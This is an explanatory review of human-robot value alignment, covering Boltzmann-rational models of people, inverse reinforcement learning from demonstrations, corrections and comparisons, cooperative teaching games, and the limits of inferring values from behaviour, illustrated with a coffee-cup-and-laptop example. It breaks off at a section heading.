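# Human-robot value alignment through interactive and interpretable learning, and the limits of rational models of people

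## What aligning a robot with its user means

Human-robot value alignment is the problem of getting a robot to pursue the outcomes its user cares about, in the way the user would want. It matters most for assistive robots, which help people with everyday tasks such as fetching, feeding or preparing food. The people who live or work with these robots, called end-users, seldom know any robotics, but they are the ones who know what they want. Researchers therefore study how end-users can teach a robot, what the robot can infer from that teaching, and how end-users can check what it has learned.

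### The cup and the laptop

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table to the person who asked for it, and the shortest path runs over a laptop. The person pushes the arm sideways so that the cup goes around. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) used tasks like this in the experiments for *Physical Interaction as Communication*, in which the arm carried a cup over a laptop, tilted the cup, or held it too high above the table. The usual controller for an arm that works near people gives way under the hand and then returns to the planned path, because it treats a push as a disturbance. The person would have to hold the arm away from the laptop all the way across, and do it again with the next cup. For the push to count as teaching, it has to change what the robot does after the person lets go.

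The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A *reward function* scores outcomes, and roboticists use it as the mathematical stand-in for what a person values. Both belong to the *Markov decision process*, the standard description of a task in which each choice affects the next. Its parts are:

- S, the states the world can be in (where the arm, the cup and the laptop are);
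- A, the actions open to the robot (the torques its motors can apply);
- T, the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state;
- ρ, the probability of starting in each state;
- γ, a discount factor that sets how much less a later reward counts than an early one;
- R, the reward function.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Once the robot has all six parts, it only has to calculate the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, though this is often hard.

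In *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, Matthew Gombolay (2024) models the learning problem as a Markov decision process without the reward function R, written ⟨S, A, T, γ, ρ⟩, plus whatever data the person supplies. R exists only in the person's mind. The robot has to learn either a policy that matches what the person expects or a reward function that matches what the person values. Losey and colleagues describe the same gap by treating the person's priorities as a hidden part of the state. A robot arm can observe a cup and a laptop, for example, but not how much the laptop matters to the person, so it treats each push from the person as evidence of those priorities.

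A made-up example shows what the missing part does. Suppose the direct path is 80 centimetres long, with 30 of them over the laptop, and the way round is 110 centimetres. A path's score is minus its length, minus *w* times the length of the stretch over the laptop. With *w* = 0, the direct path wins, at −80 against −110. With *w* = 2, the direct path scores −140 and the arm goes round. The two tie at *w* = 1. So a robot that starts with *w* = 0 and is pushed toward the longer path has reason to raise *w* above 1, but only if the push was about the laptop, and much of the difficulty of the subject lies in working out whether it was.

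### Behaviour and values

Gombolay distinguishes two kinds of alignment and holds that a robot needs both. *Behaviour alignment* concerns means, and requires the robot to act as the person would want, given what the robot observes. *Value alignment* concerns outcomes, and requires the robot to have inferred which outcomes the person wants and the limits on reaching them.

A robot can easily behave as its user wants without having learned what the user values. An arm that has learned to swing left after lifting a cup of coffee will serve it safely as long as the laptop stays on the right. If the laptop is moved to the left, the arm will carry the coffee over the keys. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) reports a similar failure. The researchers recorded movements that led an arm away from a laptop with a harmless cup beside it, and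 trained several models on them to predict which places the arm should avoid. All the models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, and none identified the laptop as the object to avoid. The researchers made the movements themselves, so inexperienced teaching does not explain the result. A movement away from the laptop was also a movement away from the cup, so the data did not show which of the two mattered.

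Conversely, an arm may give the laptop exactly the right weight and still serve its user badly, because its planner tries too few paths to find a way around the laptop, or because it brakes late and spills coffee on the keyboard. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) names both kinds of failure. It uses "action misalignment" for cases where the plan looks right but the motion violates what people want, and "reasoning-action misalignment" for a category that includes doing the right thing for the wrong internal reasons. Someone who only watches the arm will notice the spilled coffee, but won't notice the wrong reasons until a different table setup exposes them.

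The distinction between means and outcomes is less clear than the definitions suggest. In the experiments of Losey and colleagues, the reward function scores the path itself by the cup's angle, its height above the table and its distance from the laptop. The robot therefore treats a preference about how to carry the cup as part of the person's values. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) also reviews work on physically assistive robots and finds that the final goal of a task is often the same for everyone, but people differ over how the robot should reach it.

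Some evidence suggests that untrained teachers make roughly Gombolay's distinction on their own. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, one cleaning a floor and one pushing a box of medication toward a patient, and asked how they would help. Some of the 204 answers were about how the robot moved ("I would aim for it to slow down a bit"), some were about the result (not damaging the furniture), and others were about what the robot ought to know, such as where the furniture stands. The participants never interacted with a robot, so the study doesn't show whether they could teach what they wanted to. Hilpert and colleagues also acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a wish for more precise movement may really be a wish to avoid accidents. In the coffee example, a practical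 test is to move the laptop and see whether the arm still does what the person wants.

"Values" is also a broad term for a preference about the distance between a cup and a laptop. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes the range of values a home robot would have to model, from morality through cultural commitments such as vegetarianism and household rules about shoes to individual preferences. Most of the experiments with cups and laptops concern individual preferences. Research on AI value alignment often uses the term loosely. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on the subject, of which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

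A robot can try to learn either a person's behaviour or the values behind it. *Behaviour cloning* fits a policy to the teacher's examples, so that the robot moves its arm as the teacher did in the same state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain what the teacher did, and for a policy that scores well on it. Cloning does not require an explanation of why the person went round the laptop, but it gives little guidance when the table looks unlike the examples, whereas a robot with a reward function can make a new plan. Losey and colleagues compared a related pair of methods in simulation. One robot bent its path in the direction of each push and learned nothing else. The other treated the bent path as evidence about the reward and replanned the whole trip. It needed fewer corrections, and after four it kept the coffee clear of the laptop by itself.

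### Why the user has to teach, and how

Losey and colleagues assume that objectives differ from one end-user to the next and, for the same person, from task to task and even from day to day. For example, the laptop may stop mattering once the cup has a lid. If so, an engineer can't set *w* once at the factory for everyone. Gombolay adds an economic reason. Robots have traditionally needed consultants to program and install them, which paid off in industries with large volumes and fairly static products, such as car manufacturing, but households lack those conditions. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that the end-user robots now on sale adapt to their users either in very limited ways or in much the same way for everyone.

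Telling a modern model what to care about does not reliably work either. *RobotValues* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in both images and text, in household scenarios where values conflict. By default the models favoured safety over privacy, and explicit instructions to prioritise a given value often failed to override such defaults. Some people also want some control for its own sake. *Improving through Interaction* reviews findings that users can experience a fully autonomous assistive robot as a loss of agency.

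Teaching is a loop in which the person gives some input, the robot interprets it and acts, and the person judges the result and teaches again. The robot's interpretation depends on a *human model*, its assumption about how a person's values produce what the person does. If the model treats pushes as random, equally likely whatever the person wants, then a push contains no information about *w* and the robot can ignore it. The same push becomes evidence about *w* if the model assumes that people push toward results they prefer. Losey and colleagues make this second assumption, using a form of the Boltzmann-rational model in which people are more likely to make a correction the more they value its result. The robot can't tell from the force on its arm which model is true, so the designer has to choose one.

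Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, give the field that studies this loop its name and a definition with four conditions:

- at least one robot interacts with at least one person;
- the robot gets better at a task because of the interaction;
- what the person does influences the robot's behaviour;
- what the robot does influences the person's input.

The last condition excludes much robot learning. A robot that trains alone on stored recordings does not meet it, no matter how many people made the recordings. A robotic wheelchair would meet it by changing how it steers in response to its user's feedback.

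Baraka and colleagues sort the person's input into four main types. At the coffee table, the person can guide the arm along the whole route (a demonstration), which is concrete but tiring and covers only the situations shown. They can push the arm off a bad path (a correction), which is quick but leaves the rest of the task unspecified. They can say "good" or "bad" after a delivery (an evaluation), which takes almost no effort but doesn't tell the robot what to change. Or they can watch several deliveries and put them in order (a ranking), which captures slight preferences but helps little when every delivery was poor. Spoken language can serve as more than one of these types.

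"Interactive" refers to the two-way influence in this loop, and "interpretable" to what the person can see of it. Baraka and colleagues list interpretability among the desirable properties of such systems, meaning that the person can understand how the robot learns or why it acts as it does. They want it both for alignment and for the quality of the teaching. A small result in the 2021 study by Losey and colleagues suggests that people may not be able to tell what a robot has learned from its behaviour alone. Ten people corrected a real robot arm that either learned from their pushes or only gave way to them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm at 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other, but they did not find it significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm would sometimes "fall into another mode".

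All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers chose the objective and showed them the correct path beforehand. So the experiment tested whether people can communicate a known goal by pushing the robot, which is easier than inferring a goal that only the person knows. Still, it exposed the gap that interpretable learning is supposed to close, either through a policy that a person can read, such as a small decision tree, or through an explanation that the robot gives alongside a policy nobody can read. Gombolay cites an earlier experiment from his group in which people who had only the robot's attempts to guide them got worse at teaching it.

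### The spherical human

Gombolay argues that researchers typically treat the people who teach robots as "oracles", sources of correct answers without the cognitive biases of real people, and that this is one reason interactive robot learning has not moved beyond the laboratory. In his subtitle, he tells roboticists not to assume a "spherical human", a reference to an old joke in which a physicist simplifies a dairy farmer's problem by assuming a spherical cow.

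He gives several reasons. What people say they are doing differs from what they do, as a study of chess masters found. Experts may not think in rules they could put into words. Even skilled people perform the same task in different and suboptimal ways. In a 1992 experiment, pilots flew so differently that it was more practical to learn a separate policy for each than to pool their data. And people do not understand how robots perceive, decide and act, so they cannot easily adapt their teaching to the robot.

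This criticism comes from a short overview in the early-career track of a 2024 conference. The overview relies heavily on work by Gombolay's own group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and he co-wrote 35 of the 47 works in its reference list. *Interactive and Explainable Robot Learning* (Seraj, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a book-length review from the same university that Gombolay co-wrote, makes the case at greater length. The short paper reports no experiment that isolates the oracle assumption and measures its effect. Gombolay also names other obstacles to deployment, including expensive hardware, the difficulty of collecting real-world data and robots' lack of common sense, and it's hard to tell from his paper how much of the problem comes from the model of the human.

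Gombolay objects to treating people as unbiased oracles, but he does not deny that a person has a reward function for the robot to find. His own statement of the problem puts one in the teacher's mind, and several of the methods he recommends are forms of inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who pushes the arm clumsily or too late, or who tilts the cup while steering it away from the laptop, violates the oracle assumption but still fits his framework. Both the assumption and the framework would have trouble with a person who has no settled view about coffee and laptops until the arm starts to move.

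## Inferring values by assuming that people choose rationally

The simplest human model is that people always choose what is best by their own values. Let θ be the person's values (the weight *w* on the laptop was one example) and R(choice; θ) the reward that someone with those values gets from a choice. If such a person carries the cup straight across the table, then R(straight; θ) must be at least as high as R(detour; θ), and the robot can rule out every θ that gives the detour a higher reward.

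Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two weaknesses of methods that assume people maximise utility exactly. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that scores everything at zero. And when people behave imperfectly, there may be no reward function that makes all their choices the best ones. A single mistake can then permanently rule out the person's true values.

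The *Boltzmann-rational model* keeps the idea that people pursue what they value but lets them make mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

P(choice | θ) ∝ exp(β · R(choice; θ))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the robot divides by the sum of the same expression over the *choice set*, which holds all the options it treats as available to the person. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to the exact maximiser. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick worse options. Because β multiplies the reward, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so the robot can't determine from a person's choices alone whether they choose carefully or care strongly.

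The robot then turns the formula around with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(choice | θ) · P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the probability the robot assigned to the values θ before it observed the choice. Observing the choice raises the probability of values that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others.

### One demonstration, step by step

Suppose the short path has a penalty of 1 and passes over the laptop, while the detour has a penalty of 2. Passing over the laptop adds 0 if the person does not mind it and 3 if they do, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to each case. The person demonstrates the short path.

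Rewards are minus the costs. Someone who does not mind gets −1 from the short path and −2 from the detour. Someone who minds gets −1 − 3 = −4 from the short path and −2 from the detour. With β = 1, the formula gives these chances of seeing the short path:

- if the person does not mind: e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135) = 0.731
- if the person minds: e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.135) = 0.119

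Bayes' rule weights each by its starting probability of one half:

P(does not mind | short path) = (0.731 × 0.5) / (0.731 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.86

With β = 3, every reward counts three times as much:

- if the person does not mind: e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶) = 0.953
- if the person minds: e⁻¹² / (e⁻¹² + e⁻⁶) = 0.0025

P(does not mind | short path) = 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.0025) = 0.997

So the same demonstration leaves the robot 86% sure in one case and 99.7% sure in the other. The robot's confidence depends on how reliable it assumes the person is, and the person gave it no information about that. If the person takes the short path again, the robot with β = 1 goes from 86% to 97% sure, provided it treats the two trips as independent.

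A detour would also be weaker evidence than the short path. If the person had taken the detour, the robot with β = 1 would be only 77% sure that they mind. The detour is only 1 worse than the best choice for an indifferent person, whereas the short path is 2 worse for someone who minds, and the formula assigns higher probability to smaller mistakes.

The arm then uses this belief to choose its path. If *p* is the probability that the person minds the arm going over the laptop, the short path has an expected cost of 1 + 3*p* and the detour costs 2, so the arm should take the short path only when *p* is below one third. At even odds, it takes the detour. After the demonstration, *p* is 0.14, so it takes the short path.

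### Where the formula comes from

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) explains why the probabilities should be exponential. It derives the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a robot knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that fact. The principle of *maximum entropy* is to choose the most spread-out of these, since any other would build in an unjustified assumption. The result is the Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one β for each ε. In the laptop example, an indifferent person with β = 1 pays on average 0.27 more than necessary, and one with β = 3 pays 0.05 more.

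Jeon and colleagues go too far in concluding that satisficing and Boltzmann-rationality are equivalent. Simon's satisficer picks an option above a threshold, while the derivation fixes only the average error. Someone who picks at random among all the acceptable options satisfices in Simon's sense but violates the Boltzmann formula, because they choose the best option no more often than a barely acceptable one. The derivation is a good reason to use the formula when we know only a person's average error, but it isn't evidence about how people choose.

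Choice theorists used the formula long before roboticists did. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version for paired comparisons in 1952, and R. Duncan Luce's *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) set out a more general rule in which people choose higher-utility options more often. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes the Boltzmann form as a common case of Luce's rule. Under the formula, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the rewards of those two, whatever other options are available.

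Ziebart and colleagues applied the maximum-entropy principle to whole paths. Their method counts *features*, measurable aspects of a task such as miles of motorway or the number of hard left turns, along the routes that people took. Among the distributions over routes with the same average counts, it picks the one with the highest entropy. Each route's probability is then proportional to exp(θ · f), where f is the list of the route's feature counts and θ the list of weights. The method needs no separate β, because larger weights have the same effect as a larger β. It learns the weights by comparing the counts in the data with the counts that its current weights predict, and shifting the weights by the difference. When the counts match, the robot's behaviour gets the same average reward as the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are, as long as the reward is a weighted sum of those features.

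Earlier methods had applied the exponential formula to one action at a time, which can give different probabilities from applying it to a whole sequence of actions. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. The formula gives each route a probability of one third when applied to whole routes. When applied turn by turn, it gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, although the driver has no reason to favour the separate route.

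The 2008 test used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues trained their model on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one. The better of two turn-by-turn models reached 77.7%, and a rule that picked the fastest route reached 72.4%. The advantage over the turn-by-turn model is about one percentage point, so most of the gain over the fastest-route rule came from learning the drivers' preferences, with either kind of model. Taxi drivers also know their city well and choose routes for a living, so they are favourable subjects for a model that assumes nearly rational choice.

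### One formula for many kinds of input

A taxi driver's route is a complete example of the task. A push, a shout of "stop" or a sentence is not, and it has no obvious reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues solve this with two ingredients. One is the choice set. The other is a *grounding*, a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, which the reward function can score. They call any input that fits this scheme a *reward-rational choice*. At the coffee table it works like this:

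| Input | Choice set | What the robot scores |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Pairwise comparison | The two paths the robot offers | The path the person picks |
| Stop command | Stopping the robot, or doing nothing | For stopping, the path so far followed by standing still; for doing nothing, the whole planned path |
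| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | The average over all paths that fit the instruction |

Once the choice set and the grounding are specified, the exponential formula gives the probability of the input for any θ. Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with a prior to give a posterior distribution over θ.

The stop command shows why the unchosen options matter. The person who pressed the off switch could have let the robot carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred a motionless arm to the delivery it was about to make. Something in the rest of the arm's planned path must therefore have a low reward. Without this comparison, the robot could not learn anything about laptops from the press.

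Language works similarly. A robot arm that never moves obeys the instruction "don't go over the laptop". But the choice set also contains "stay where you are", which the person would probably have said if they wanted that, so the robot can infer that they still want the coffee. Linguists call this *pragmatic* reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues note that their formula for language is the same as the rational speech acts model, a standard model of such reasoning.

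The same method applies to evidence that people give unintentionally. If the shoes in a hallway stand in a neat row, someone put them there, so a robot can treat the state of the hallway as a choice among all the states it might have been in. If a person hits the off switch when they could have nudged the arm or spoken, that choice may also be informative, since it suggests that a nudge would not have been enough.

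If inputs are independent given θ, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each type. So a person could demonstrate a route on Monday, push the arm on Tuesday and stop it on Wednesday, and the robot would use all three inputs to update the same belief about the laptop.

The designer still decides the choice set, except in comparisons, where the robot shows the person the options. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework but treats a correction as a choice between two paths, the robot's and the corrected one. It also models a demonstration as a series of single actions, the version Ziebart and colleagues criticised. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a choice set nobody observes may be wrong, which could make the robot's conclusions wrong too.

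Larian and colleagues used the framework to compare how much different types of feedback reveal. They gave a simulated robot five pieces of feedback of a single type and measured how many reward functions still fit. Demonstrations left the fewest, because each one is treated as better than many alternatives, and stop commands left the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons revealed the most, since a person can in principle compare any two paths, including bad ones that no good demonstration would contain. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulated grid worlds, where demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Both analyses assume feedback without errors.

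Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. The robot that couldn't tell whether to avoid the laptop or the cup beside it had this problem. More movements at the same table would not have resolved the ambiguity, but moving the cup would have.

### Learning from a push

The exact calculation is too slow for physical corrections because the robot would have to weigh every possible θ against every possible push, and a person who pushes a robot's arm expects it to respond at once. Losey and colleagues therefore replace the calculation with three quick steps.

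First, the robot works out what path the person seems to want. It takes its planned path, moves the point where the person pushed, and lets the neighbouring points follow smoothly while the two ends stay fixed. Second, it assumes that people push toward paths with a higher reward, but prefer small changes because pushing takes effort. If ξ_R is the planned path and ξ_H the bent one, then

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_H; θ) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

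where λ sets how much effort counts. Third, the robot adjusts its estimate of θ by comparing the features Φ of the two paths:

new θ = old θ + α · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The constant α sets how far one push can move the estimate. If the planned path scores 0.2 for distance from the laptop, the bent path scores 0.5 and α is 1, the weight on distance rises by 0.3. The robot then replans the whole trip with the new weights. It repeats the update and replanning at every moment of the movement, so it treats one long push as many small ones.

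With these shortcuts, the robot keeps a single best guess about θ instead of a full probability distribution, so it no longer tracks how uncertain that guess is. In a simulation with only two possible values of θ, Losey and colleagues could compare the quick method with a much fuller calculation. When the simulated person's behaviour matched the model's assumptions, the loss from imperfect behaviour was 0.62 for the quick method and 0.55 for the fuller one, on a normalised scale. Both did far better than an arm that did not learn.

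A harder problem is that a push changes several features at once. Someone who presses the cup down toward the table may also pull it toward their own body, and the update rule will raise the importance of both. Losey and colleagues tried a variant that updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. When a simulated person's pushes were noisy and tended to drift toward the body, that person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps with the original rule and 3.56 with the variant. When the simulated pushes were perfect, the two rules behaved identically.

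The ten people who corrected the real arm spent less time and effort on the learning version in all three tasks. However, each task had only one unknown weight, so this experiment could not show whether real people confuse the robot by changing several features at once. The arm always resists a push slightly and pulls back toward its current plan, so that the person can feel what the plan is and whether it needs another correction.

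### Choosing what to ask

A robot that offers two paths and asks which is better can pick the pair. For two options A and B, the Boltzmann formula reduces to the one Bradley and Terry used:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B))))

Preference fine-tuning of large models uses the same formula for comparisons. People, or sometimes other models, judge which of two outputs is better. Developers then either train a neural network to score outputs so that the formula predicts those judgements, or adjust the model directly. Preference fine-tuning of large robot policies works the same way, with pairs of robot movements as the outputs. The reward function is a network with many parameters instead of a short list of weights, but the assumption about the person is the same.

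The standard method is to pick the question with the highest *information gain*, the amount by which the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty. In the laptop example, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a coin toss. Asking the person to choose between the short path and the detour removes an expected 0.30 bits if β is 1, and 0.85 bits if β is 3. Asking them to choose between two equally long detours removes none. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

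*Improving through Interaction* (2026) identifies a drawback of keeping the person's answer unpredictable, which requires the robot to offer paths that score about equally on its current estimate. As that estimate approaches the truth, the paths vary mostly in ways that the person doesn't care about, and none of them is especially good, so the person sees no improvement even though the robot is learning. The paper's alternative, CMA-ES-IG, searches near the behaviours that the person has ranked highly so far. It groups the candidates into clusters and shows one from the centre of each, so that the options stay easy to tell apart.

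In simulation, which method did better depended on how many features the robot had to weigh. For 30 rounds, 100 simulated users ranked four behaviours at a time, answering according to the Bradley–Terry model. Each method's score measured how well the estimated preference matched the true one on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged over the rounds. With 4 features, pure information gain scored 0.93 and the new method scored 0.88. With 32 features, information gain scored 0.37 and took about six seconds to compute each question, while the new method scored 0.52 and took about five milliseconds.

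In the study with real users, 14 participants aged 19 to 32 taught a robot arm how to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot how to express happiness, sadness or anger. They did this by ranking three behaviours at a time. When they ranked the methods by preference, with 2 points for first place and 0 for last, the new method averaged 1.48 and pure information gain 0.63. They also felt that the robot adapted to them more with the new method. The researchers could not measure how accurately the robots had learned, because the participants' true preferences were unknown. They also note that students may not represent the people with limited mobility for whom such robots are meant, and for whom ranking may take more effort. The result shows that a question can be informative for the algorithm but still bad for the person answering it, which the formula for information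 gain does not take into account.

### When the person knows that the robot is learning

So far, the person has simply acted on their values while the robot watched. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from them has a reason to act differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(state, person's action, robot's action; θ), but only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and sees everything the person does.

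In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot that copied the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. The shared reward in the game avoids this by making the robot's goal to get the person what they want. This gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach, without anyone having to program learning or teaching as a goal.

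Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best demonstration of a task may not be the best way to teach it. In their example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

If θ is 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot expects expert behaviour, so it infers that θ is below 0.5 and uses the average of that range, 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to the person, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each item instead, the demonstration is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that the person values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the total is 51, which is 4.08 more.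 In the best solution of the game, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert who ignores the robot does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The robot assumes that a person demonstrating a task is simply doing it well, but a perfectly rational person will violate this assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users of such robots to do so too.

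They also tested the idea in simulation, with a robot that used the method of Ziebart and colleagues. A simulated person, acting as either an expert or a teacher, steered it around a grid on which some areas were worth more than others. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teacher visited the second-best area too. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after learning from the teacher than from the expert. It did best when it expected the person to be somewhat rational, but not perfectly so. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that lead to the same path.

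The theory has an acknowledged gap. It assumes that the person and the robot can agree on the best pair of strategies in advance, but nobody can program the person. Fisac and colleagues tried to close the gap by modeling the person more realistically. Their person follows the Boltzmann formula, but the quantity in the exponent includes how each action will change the robot's belief and therefore how helpful the robot will be later. They call such a person *pedagogic*. They call the robot *pragmatic* because it interprets each action as coming from someone who knows that the robot is watching. Each player could reason endlessly about what the other thinks, so Fisac and colleagues solve for a *fixed point*, a pair of strategies in which the person's actions and the robot's interpretation of them are consistent with each other.

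They tested the idea in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen where a person wants to cook a particular recipe but does not tell the robot which. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one scenario, the person wants soup, but the robot believes they want salad, which needs spinach. On the second turn, the person does nothing. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers nothing from this. The pragmatic robot infers from the same inaction that the person does not want salad, since someone who did would have added spinach, so it makes soup.

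With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one this often:

| How rational the person is | Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic version |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching barely helps when the person is very erratic. At β = 5 it helps so much that the pair does better than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does with a perfectly rational person. But no people took part, and the simulated cook followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret it. The cook also knew what the robot believed, which a real person would have to guess from the robot's behaviour. The fixed point is also not always unique. If a person presses a blue button to ask for a red object and the robot understands it that way, their strategies fit each other as well as the obvious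 pairing would. Real people would need some way of settling on the same convention as the robot.

### What the rational human model achieves

The greatest advantage of the Boltzmann-rational model over exact maximisation, for robots that learn from untrained teachers, is that the robot can recover from a teacher's mistakes. Suppose a person who doesn't mind the laptop accidentally carries the cup around it once. A robot with β = 1 becomes 77% sure that they mind. If the person takes the short path on the next two trips, the robot becomes 92% sure that they don't. A robot that assumed exact maximisation would have ruled out the truth after the first trip and had no way to account for the second.

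The model also needs only a reward function, a choice set and one number for reliability from the designer, with no theory of attention, memory or habit. Its probabilities change smoothly with θ, which suits the optimisation methods that engineers already use. In the setting that Ziebart and colleagues studied, where actions have predictable results, such methods cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Someone who invents a new way of giving feedback can define its choice set and grounding and keep the rest of the system.

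Researchers can also use the formula to simulate any number of teachers, and much of the evidence above comes from such simulations. They show that a method works if people choose as the formula describes. The data on real people came from a set of taxi records and two studies with 24 participants in total, and researchers did not use any of it to check whether a Boltzmann distribution describes how people teach. Jeon and colleagues warn that if it does not, a robot that adapts to its user may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

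## What goes wrong when the human model is false

Real teachers may not choose as the Boltzmann formula describes. Critics conclude that a robot cannot recover a person's values from behaviour unless it assumes something about how those values produce the behaviour. Watching the person for a lifetime would not remove the need for this assumption. Critics also conclude that a false assumption leads the robot to the wrong values, but the harm depends on what is false about the assumption, and some false assumptions do no harm.

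### Different values, same behaviour

Suppose Ann and Ben both carry coffee straight over the laptop. As before, the short path costs 1 and the detour costs 2. Ann would lose 30 if coffee spilled on the laptop, but she thinks the chance of a spill is 1 in 100. Ben would lose only 3, and he correctly puts the chance at 1 in 10. Each expects crossing the laptop to add 0.3 to the cost, so each compares 1.3 with 2 and takes the short path. If Ann always underestimates the chance of a spill by a factor of ten, she and Ben will make the same choices whatever the cup or table. A robot that knows the true risk should still take the detour for Ann, because her expected cost on the short path is 1 + 30 × 0.1 = 4, and the short path for Ben, whose expected cost is 1.3.

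Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because the planner can be a rule that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. They assume the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. This problem is worse than the robot's confusion between the laptop and the cup beside it, which moving the cup would have resolved.

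The usual way around such impossibility results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the reward function and the planner. Any pair that explains the behaviour can also generate it, so no pair can be much shorter than a bare description of the behaviour. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

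- The person values nothing and would act this way regardless. A robot that believed this would have no goal.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and always takes the most rewarding action. A robot that believed this would copy the person's mistakes.
- The person hates doing exactly what they do, and always takes the least rewarding action. A robot that believed this would avoid everything the person does.

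Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length that fits the same behavior. Someone who plans well and dislikes long trips and coffee near laptops behaves exactly like someone who enjoys both but always picks the option they like least.

A realistic account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture that such details make the realistic account longer than the absurd ones, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. The result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one can design a language that makes any chosen account short.

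Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and errors, so they must share some of these assumptions. A robot would need them even if it asked people what they want, because it would have to assume that people know their own values and report them accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their values.

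The argument is less damaging for assistive robots than it first appears, because a designer can safely rule out people who always choose the worst option. But Ann and Ben are both ordinary people, and the Boltzmann formula doesn't distinguish between them. A robot that assumes people know the true risk of a spill will conclude that Ann cares as little about the laptop as Ben does.

### Which false assumptions do no harm

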